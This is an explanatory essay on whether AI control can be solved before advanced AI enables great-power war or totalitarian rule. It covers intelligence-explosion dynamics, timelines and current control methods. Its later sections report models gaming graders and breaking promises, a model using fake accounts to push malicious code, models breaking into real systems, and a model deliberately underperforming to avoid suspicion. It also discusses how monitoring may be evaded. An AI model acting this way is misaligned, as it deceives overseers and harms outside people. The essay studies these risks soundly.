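# Can the AI control problem be solved in time to avoid a great-power war or totalitarian rule?

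## What the question asks

The AI control problem is how to ensure that AI systems more capable than people act as people intend, and that people can correct them when they do not. It covers alignment (giving an AI system the goals its designers mean it to have), oversight (checking what the system does) and containment (limiting what it can do). Three other terms are central to the debate, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses them in their now common senses. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

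The question is partly about whether engineers can solve the control problem in time and partly about who would own the solution. Without a solution, people may lose the ability to constrain or correct AI systems that act against their intentions, which is known as loss of control. But a solution would also be dangerous, because it would give the person, company or government that had it an obedient and extremely capable AI, which they could use to win a war or run a police state.

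### Two statements of the control problem

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated control as a principal–agent problem, which is what economists call the problem that arises when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act for it and the agent has aims of its own. Someone who pays for a superintelligence faces two such problems. The first is that the programmers may not build what the sponsor asked for. Employers have long experience with this problem and use measures such as background checks and auditors to deal with it. The second is that the finished system may not do what the project wants. Engineers normally test a product in the laboratory, release it gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Bostrom thought this approach fails for a superintelligence, because a system that can plan strategically may behave well under test in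 order to be released. He called the later change of conduct a treacherous turn.

He sorted the remaining methods into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet and letting it communicate only through a human gatekeeper, though a superintelligence might well win the gatekeeper over. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, which are hard to specify precisely. Even the science-fiction rule that a robot may not injure a human being is too vague to apply without a definition of harm.

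Bostrom argued that, whatever control method developers choose, they need it in place before a system becomes superintelligent, and it has to work in the first such system, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop people from replacing it. He therefore warned that "we will only get one chance". How far that is true depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves gradually, developers get many chances to find and fix faults in weaker systems, but those fixes still have to work the first time in a system that can resist correction.

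The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), defined the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". He traced it to the way his field defines intelligence. On the standard definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People write the objective, the machine does the rest, and people are bad at writing objectives. His everyday example is the algorithm that picks what a social media user sees, with clicks as its objective. One way to get more clicks is to show users what they like. Another is to change the users, since people with more extreme views are easier to predict. (Russell goes on to link such algorithms to the resurgence of fascism, which is a lot to hang on one mechanism. The mechanism itself is clear enough.)

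His remedy, summarized in *If We Succeed* (2022), is to leave the machine uncertain about the true objective, so that it has a reason to defer to people. To see why this might work, suppose a machine is considering a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to its owner and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner switch it off, and the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, the owner stops the bad plan and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, for a plan of unknown value *u*, deferring is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than the better of acting and doing nothing. The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain what its owner wants, and it weakens if the owner is a poor judge. Developers would also need a way to train this uncertainty into a real system and keep it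 there.

Neither statement specifies who would control the AI. Bostrom's sponsor can be anyone from a single individual to humanity as a whole, so by his definition, a superintelligence that faithfully served a dictator would solve the control problem. Russell writes of "us", although three years later he noted that corporations, elites or countries might try to hoard the technology.

### What would count as a solution

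At a minimum, solving the control problem means controlling one superintelligence. Its developer could show, before release, that it follows its instructions and lets people correct it, even when it would benefit from deceiving them.

Controlling one AI would not protect anyone from the next. Bostrom points out that an AI deliberately crippled by its makers may be perfectly safe, but an intelligence explosion would then start from some other system, perhaps slightly later. The same problem arises if the makers of a well-controlled AI leave a careless rival free to continue. Safeguards also take money and time, and Bostrom expected that projects in a close race might skimp on them. A solution that protects everybody therefore has to reach every developer who could build such a system. Either it takes little enough money and time that all of them adopt it willingly, or somebody has to be able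 to stop those who won't.

Control also has to last through later generations of AI. Russell wanted machines to remain beneficial "forever". That is difficult because a method that relies on people reading an AI system's work becomes unreliable once people can no longer follow it. And if each generation of AI helps build the next, a hidden fault in one can pass to its successors. Either people have to renew control at each jump in capability, or the systems already under control have to do it.

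### Great-power war and totalitarian rule

A great power is a state with the military and economic strength to contend with any other. The United States and China clearly qualify today, and most analysts add Russia because of its nuclear arsenal. In a great-power war, the armed forces of great powers fight each other directly, as they did in the two world wars, so wars they wage through smaller allies do not count.

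Under totalitarian rule, a person or small group controls all of public and private life, with no checks on their power and no means of removing them. Ordinary authoritarian rulers also hold on to political power, but they leave much of daily life alone.

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe sorts the extreme risks of AI into four clusters, which include both dangers and the control problem. One runs from inequality and social turbulence to authoritarianism, with surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons making totalitarian rule more durable. Another is great-power war, which could come from sudden shifts in power or from crises that escalate faster than people can manage. A third joins control and alignment to the old problem of political order. The fourth is the erosion of things people value, such as safety and privacy, under the pressure of competition.

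The most useful part of this scheme is that it pairs AI control with political order. Dafoe argues that societies already struggle to control armies, corporations and political parties, and that their patchwork solutions sometimes fail, as in a military coup. He expects this problem to intertwine with AI control as AI makes some of those bodies more powerful. Controlling a military AI system would then require both that the system obey its general and that the general obey the constitution.

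### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan reviewed the historical cases in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and found little sign that misery brought totalitarian regimes down. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved, and both ruled until they died.

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. In the Soviet Union and China, the change came when new leaders took over. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave laborers. By the 1980s the party was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate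 reforms escalated until the state collapsed. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping kept the dictatorship but turned it from totalitarian to authoritarian.

Caplan argues that the successors softened mostly because they had stopped believing in the system. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out such comparisons by closing its borders, but a closed country stops learning from others, falls behind and may end up at its neighbors' mercy. The sample is tiny (he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point), and North Korea has so far combined isolation with three generations of family rule. Still, on his account, a regime that hopes to be permanent has to deal with succession, loss of belief and outside rivals.

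Caplan had brain scans, genetic screening and longer lifespans in mind rather than AI, but his reasoning carries over.

- Succession looks the easiest for AI to remove. A system that never ages could go on enforcing a founder's instructions after the founder's death, or screen every candidate for the leadership for private doubts. The second use matters more than watching the public, because in Caplan's view a few thousand arrests a year were enough to keep the Soviet population in fear, and the real threat was closet sceptics inside the party.
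- Loss of belief would matter less if machines did the work of officials and police. A disillusioned officer can refuse an order. A well-controlled AI system would carry it out.
- Outside rivals are harder to remove, since they would have AI too. A regime whose own AI systems did its research might close its borders without stagnating, but it would still have to keep up.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years, and then lasts a thousand years or more, at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These are one economist's guesses, made long before current AI, but the 250-fold difference suggests that the survival of rival countries matters a great deal.

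### Decisive strategic advantage

A state or group could remove its rivals only if it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower them all. Caplan doubted in a footnote that anyone could get such a lead from AI, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the first mover could exploit it.

The history of technology races gives him some support. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the atomic bomb to human spaceflight, and found that the runner-up trailed the leader by one month to five years. But a lead of a few months could be enough if progress speeds up near the end. In Bostrom's example, an AI project takes nine months to get from human level to the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start then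 reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system drives most of its own improvement.

The value of such a lead is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by building a leak-proof missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Whoever holds the lead may also choose not to use it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and some prominent thinkers, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. Instead, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin refused.

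### What "in time" means

Judging whether the control problem can be solved "in time" means comparing three dates. The control date is when control methods become good enough for the systems developers are building at that point. The power date is when AI becomes powerful enough to determine who rules, either by winning wars or by holding down a population. The reaction date is when states begin to act on the prospect of AI that powerful.

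Avoiding loss of control requires the control date to come before the power date. Avoiding war may require control even earlier, because governments respond to what they expect. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear had no basis. Suppose control becomes good enough in 2034, two years before AI could decide who rules. If a rival government concludes in 2031 that it will be at the other side's mercy within five years, and attacks, control comes three years too late to prevent that war.

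Solving the control problem sooner might not help avoid a war. A government that fears domination has at least as much to fear from a superintelligence that obeys its enemy as from one that obeys nobody, and news of a breakthrough in control could even bring the reaction date forward. Even a very early control date doesn't rule out totalitarian rule. To prevent that, courts, legislatures and other checks on whoever commands the AI have to be strong enough by the power date.

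None of the three happens on a single day. Control can be good enough for one generation of AI but too weak for the next, and states react gradually, using export controls and espionage long before they would fire missiles.

### Four outcomes

1. War before superintelligence exists. An intelligence service reports that a rival power is a year away from superintelligence. Its government bombs the rival's data centers, the rival retaliates, and the fighting spreads.
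2. Loss of control. A company puts a superintelligence that has passed every test in charge of its research. The system copies itself to computers that the company cannot reach and blocks every attempt to shut it down.
3. Control held by a few. A president and a handful of aides have sole command of a superintelligence that runs the police drones and reads all private messages. It does exactly what they ask, and they cancel the elections.
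4. Control under accountable government. Superintelligent systems work within the law, several independent bodies must approve their most dangerous uses, and the voters can still throw the government out.

Solving the control problem rules out only the second of these outcomes, and does so fully only if every developer applies the solution to every generation of AI. The third and fourth require a solution, while the first can happen with or without one. One outcome can also follow another, for example if the winner of a war keeps its AI for itself.

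*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) grades four strategies separately on loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in (a regime or set of values becoming practically impossible to change). The paper is by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and its grades are the judgments of a group that favors halting frontier AI development. They illustrate how much these risks can differ under a single strategy. A US government project to reach advanced AI first scored well on keeping the technology from terrorists and badly on everything else. In a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, the team rated the risk of loss of control as middling and the risk of war as high. Even the team's preferred policy, an internationally coordinated halt, got only a middling grade on lock-in.

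## How much time the pace of AI progress leaves

The time left to solve the control problem depends on how fast AI is improving and how much faster it will improve as AI systems take over the research. Until 2026, outsiders could mostly only guess at this speedup. That year, the leading companies began to publish figures on it, and one of them let evaluators look inside the company.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

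AI evaluations that their makers expected to stay hard for years now become too easy within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). To keep measuring progress, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, the group put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, about 20 points above the 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored a year earlier. The trend since September 2024 was about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration, with the best score rising almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

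METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something more concrete, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human programmer, which METR measured by hiring programmers and timing them, according to Understanding AI. GPT-2 (2019) could manage tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 (2025) tasks of about three hours. That 5,400-fold increase is a little over twelve doublings in six and a half years, or roughly one every six months. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours and that it does not estimate anything beyond that. The trend may well have steepened this year, but the test no longer includes tasks long enough to show whether it has.

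Anthropic has also begun to report how much of the work of building its Claude models Claude does itself, using a measure described in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude also worked alongside people on more than 90% of the research, but did no part of it fully autonomously. The 26% figure is uncertain because Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, though it is hard to attribute the whole rise to rating error. Similarly, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

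None of this proves that AI itself is improving faster, because researchers can produce far more code without learning much more. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October to find out whether it is. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

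The doubling depends on how the scores are analyzed. Other defensible analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders cannot check it, whichever conclusion it supports. The speedup still comes mainly from AI helping people. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

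Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies train them on more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold.

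In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about a fivefold labor speedup. It criticized Anthropic for implying something like fortyfold, a figure Anthropic had used to argue that a doubling was still far off.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly this point, when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

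### How an intelligence explosion would work

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the compute used to train the largest AI models grows about 4.5-fold. Better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective each year, and improvements made after the main training run add roughly another factor of three. Together, these trends have the same effect as increasing training compute more than 30-fold a year. Once AI does about as much total thinking as people do, the growth rate of research as a whole jumps toward that of AI.

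An intelligence explosion requires one thing more, which is that the research feeds back into AI itself:

1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research in place of people.
2. A company runs a great many of them on the computers it already has.
3. They find more efficient algorithms, so the same computers can now run more AI researchers.
4. The larger staff finds the next improvement, and so on round the loop.

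Each trip round the loop adds researchers, but it also uses up the easiest discoveries. Ord sets out the contest between the two with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labor, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

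While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the labor force is the available compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent *r* is the returns parameter. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that, with compute fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). Whenever the software doubles in efficiency, its growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^(r−1), and the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, each takes longer than the one before, and above 1, each is faster. So everything turns on whether λ is larger than β, or in words, whether the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty. (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a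 research group in Oxford, use the same letter for the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. That is λ divided by β, so the threshold is still 1.)

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3. Then *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 4.2 and the third 2.9, and the infinite series sums to 6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. The table compares this with three other cases that also begin with a six-month doubling.

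| Each doubling takes | Value of *r* | Time to 32-fold (5 doublings) | Time to about 1,000-fold (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | about 1.5 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 0.7 times as long, but never under 2 months | about 1.5 at first | 17 months | 27 months |
| the same time | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | about 0.7 | 45 months | 13 years |

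Nobody in this field seems to think that software will become infinitely efficient in month 20. Ord reads the model as fitting for a while until some limit takes over, just as bacteria multiply exponentially until they run out of food. It is more worrying that the explosive case looks ordinary at first. After a year, software in the top row is about 6 times as efficient as it was at the start, while software that doubles in efficiency every six months is 4 times as efficient. The measurements are so rough that a government could easily miss this difference, eight months before the model reaches infinite efficiency.

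Whether *r* is above 1 is also hard to establish in advance. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period cannot settle the question, because the outcome depends on the entire later path. A few months of accelerating scores are therefore only weak evidence for an explosion. AI researchers have long been split. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was in the 41–60% band, as it had been since 2016.

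### What would slow it down

Compute is the most immediate limit. The equation holds *C* fixed while the number of AI researchers running on it grows, but those researchers need the same chips for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, λ is about one half, and *r* is above 1 only if β is below one half. Companies can buy more chips, but building factories and power stations takes years. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, shortages of energy and chips stall the trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far.

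Experiments also take time, no matter how many researchers there are. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one trip round the loop takes. It may be seconds for an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions, months for a better way of training a large model, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. He proves that growth can't become vertical unless the generation time shrinks toward zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. If it shrinks to some minimum instead, and each trip still improves the software by the same proportion, growth settles into a fast exponential. In the second row of the table, where each trip doubles efficiency and takes at least two months, the thousandfold improvement comes eight months later than in the first row.

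People are another bottleneck as long as they remain part of the process. Anthropic has found that human code review now slows its engineers down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one part of a process only exposes the next slowest part. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. A company can remove this limit by letting AI approve the work of AI, but that would also remove a check on what the systems are doing.

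Data may also limit progress. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees that AI's need for huge amounts of data is the strongest remaining reason to think progress could stall. But he argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this need matters less for AI research, where companies can generate data in bulk. If he is right, AI could become superb at improving AI while remaining mediocre at tasks such as judging whether a rival government is bluffing.

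METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding on trust.

An intelligence explosion that ends early could still leave very little time. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the last century had been sped up by the same factor, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert thought they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide. Legislatures, treaty talks and military chains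 of command would still run at human speed, and some, such as a conference that meets once a year, follow fixed calendars.

### The case for slower change

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim for which its proponents have offered too little evidence. His reasons for doubting it are that ideas get harder to find, some part of the process always holds back the rest, and physical resources run short. He also points to fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

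The equation already accounts for the first three objections through β and the limits on *C* and on generation time. These factors could make an explosion fail, but nobody has measured them well enough to show that they will. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains, so when a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Still, Thorstad's complaint about the burden of proof was fair when he made it, and METR's doubling only partly answers it. A single doubling of the pace, at one company over one year, could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain from AI that writes code.

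In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They treat this spread as separate from inventing AI methods and building useful products. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Hospitals, banks and armies have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes could kill people.

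Some of the current evidence supports them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and held it to the standard they expect of people. The best models scored 65% on average. They also note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores, partly because companies sometimes train their models to do well on the tests. But revenue growth at the leading AI companies sped up in 2026, when one would expect it to slow as they got bigger. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* calls the acceleration "simply astonishing", though it says this may be a temporary burst from coding tools.

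However, slow adoption delays AI progress less than it seems to. An AI company can use AI for its own research before any hospital or bank adopts its product, so the loop could run while the rest of the economy looks much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a better reason to expect a delay in the power date, the point at which AI can determine who rules. An army has to buy drones, rewrite its doctrine and train its officers before better AI can help it win battles, and a police state has to connect its cameras and files. That could take years even after a superintelligence exists, unless the superintelligence finds a route that needs little equipment, such as a cyberattack. Rival governments may act before they know whether such a route exists.

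### What the forecasts measure

As of July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research and development will be fully automated is the end of 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

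An outside panel gave very different dates when the Forecasting Research Institute polled it in April and May, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. The panel estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
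|---|---|---|
| Todd (November 2026) | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's AI research | end of 2027, if the trend continues |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | an automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028, as a goal |
| Kokotajlo (July 2026) | full automation of AI research and development | end of 2028, median |
| Clark (May 2026) | an AI model fully trains its successor | end of 2028, over 60% likely |
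| Superforecasters (April–May 2026) | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, median |
| Experts (April–May 2026) | the same | 2050, median |

Part of the gap arises because the panel's milestone covers every occupation, while AI research is only one. AI researchers work on computers and can often measure whether a change helped, and the companies have strong reasons to automate their work first. The panel's milestone isn't reached until the slowest occupation to automate is done, which might be one where feedback takes years or the important knowledge was never written down. The panel also assumed that the milestone arrives this century, and without that assumption its medians could only be later.

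The definitions can hardly explain a twenty-year gap, though, if an intelligence explosion follows soon after automation. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's date for automating AI research but still expects everything else to take until 2050 must believe that *r* is below 1, that some limit slows progress early, or that the remaining skills depend on experience that even a vast number of automated AI researchers can't get quickly. Kokotajlo expects none of these to delay progress for long. The disagreement is therefore at least as much about what happens after AI research is automated as about when it is automated. Neither forecast took account of METR's November assessment. Cotra thinks a naive reading of it points to shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected.

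By Kokotajlo's median forecast, people working on control have about two years before AI research can go on without human researchers. The panel's dates seem to allow more than twenty, but they are a poor guide to the power date, because to win a war a state needs AI that is far better than people at only a few things, such as breaking into computers, designing weapons and running a campaign.

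## How well today's most capable AI systems are controlled

If AI can do AI research without people by the end of 2028, developers will still be using control methods much like today's. They use several at once, so one can catch what another misses. OpenAI lists safety training, tests of behavior, code review by AI agents and monitoring of the reasoning its models write down. Researchers also try to read what happens inside a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved", which makes it more important to watch what AI systems do.

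### Training towards a written description

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge and skills but no settled way of behaving. The developer then writes down how it should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks. A grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Some graders check for the behavior the document describes, while others check only whether the model finished the task.

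This works well enough for everyday use. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want if it could think everything through over what an average person would want, though he found it a close call.

The weakness is that a grader scores what a model does, not why. A model that does what its developers intend gets the same scores as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained two copies of one model on opposite sets of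 invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model followed the grader, the first copy would break the promise more often than the second. If it followed OpenAI's leadership, the second copy would break it more often.

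The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit. The training run included no safety training, which should correct this behavior, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims to please its grader, but not how many released models are like that. Højmark and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that more training would fix the problem. A model that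 correctly predicts what the grader wants gets full marks, so the training process has nothing to penalize. Its behavior would depart from its developers' intentions only where the grader is absent or easy to fool, but a superintelligence doing work that people can't follow would be in that position most of the time.

### Testing before release

Before a model is released, developers and outside testers put it in situations where it could misbehave and see what it does. AISI, for example, tests whether models sabotage safety research. In one test, the model gets ordinary research tasks, such as adjusting how much autonomy a future model will have, and the testers look for sabotage that nobody asked for. In another, the model takes over partway through a sabotage attempt, and the testers see whether it continues. AISI ran both tests on early versions of two Claude models before their release.

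Bad behavior in a test like this is strong evidence of a fault, but good behavior is weaker evidence that there is none, because the model may have detected that it was being tested. When Højmark and colleagues simply told GPT-5.5 that users wanted one coding style and the grader another, it treated the contrast as a test and followed the users' preference, so they used invented documents instead. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a good alignment test score published by a company may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

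In one of AISI's tests, a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI each investigated, and they agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed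 they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because the models would do well in either case.

Developers can also miss misbehavior that is sitting in their own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, until it was collecting transcripts for METR in August. A much wider search, of 481 million transcripts, turned up nothing else as serious. (Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged, since no human staff could.)

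### Reading a model's internal workings

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to concepts, such as lying or being tested. In one simple method, they record the activations while the model processes true and false statements, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They can then run the probe on new text. They can also alter a pattern to see whether it affects the model's behavior.

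If these methods worked reliably, they would be the best answer to Bostrom's treacherous turn, because they don't depend on the model's behavior. They already detect some things that don't appear in models' written output. Højmark and colleagues note that some of the evidence that current models reason about their graders comes only from activations.

But researchers mostly find the patterns they look for. Nobody has a complete catalog of the concepts inside a large model, so failing to find a plan to deceive is only weak evidence that none exists. A probe trained on simple lies staged in a laboratory may miss a scheme that the model represents differently. Researchers also have to recheck their tools on each new model. AISI judged in December that other methods can't yet fully replace reading what models write.

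### Monitoring written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. On hard problems they use it to work out intermediate steps. Developers have a second AI system read this reasoning and flag signs of bad intent. Højmark and colleagues describe a case documented by Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To anyone who saw only the solution, it would have looked like honest, mediocre work.

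Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but possibly fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). It works best if a model has to write its reasoning down to solve hard problems and can't easily control what it writes. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave evidence that the second condition held, but both conditions have weakened since.

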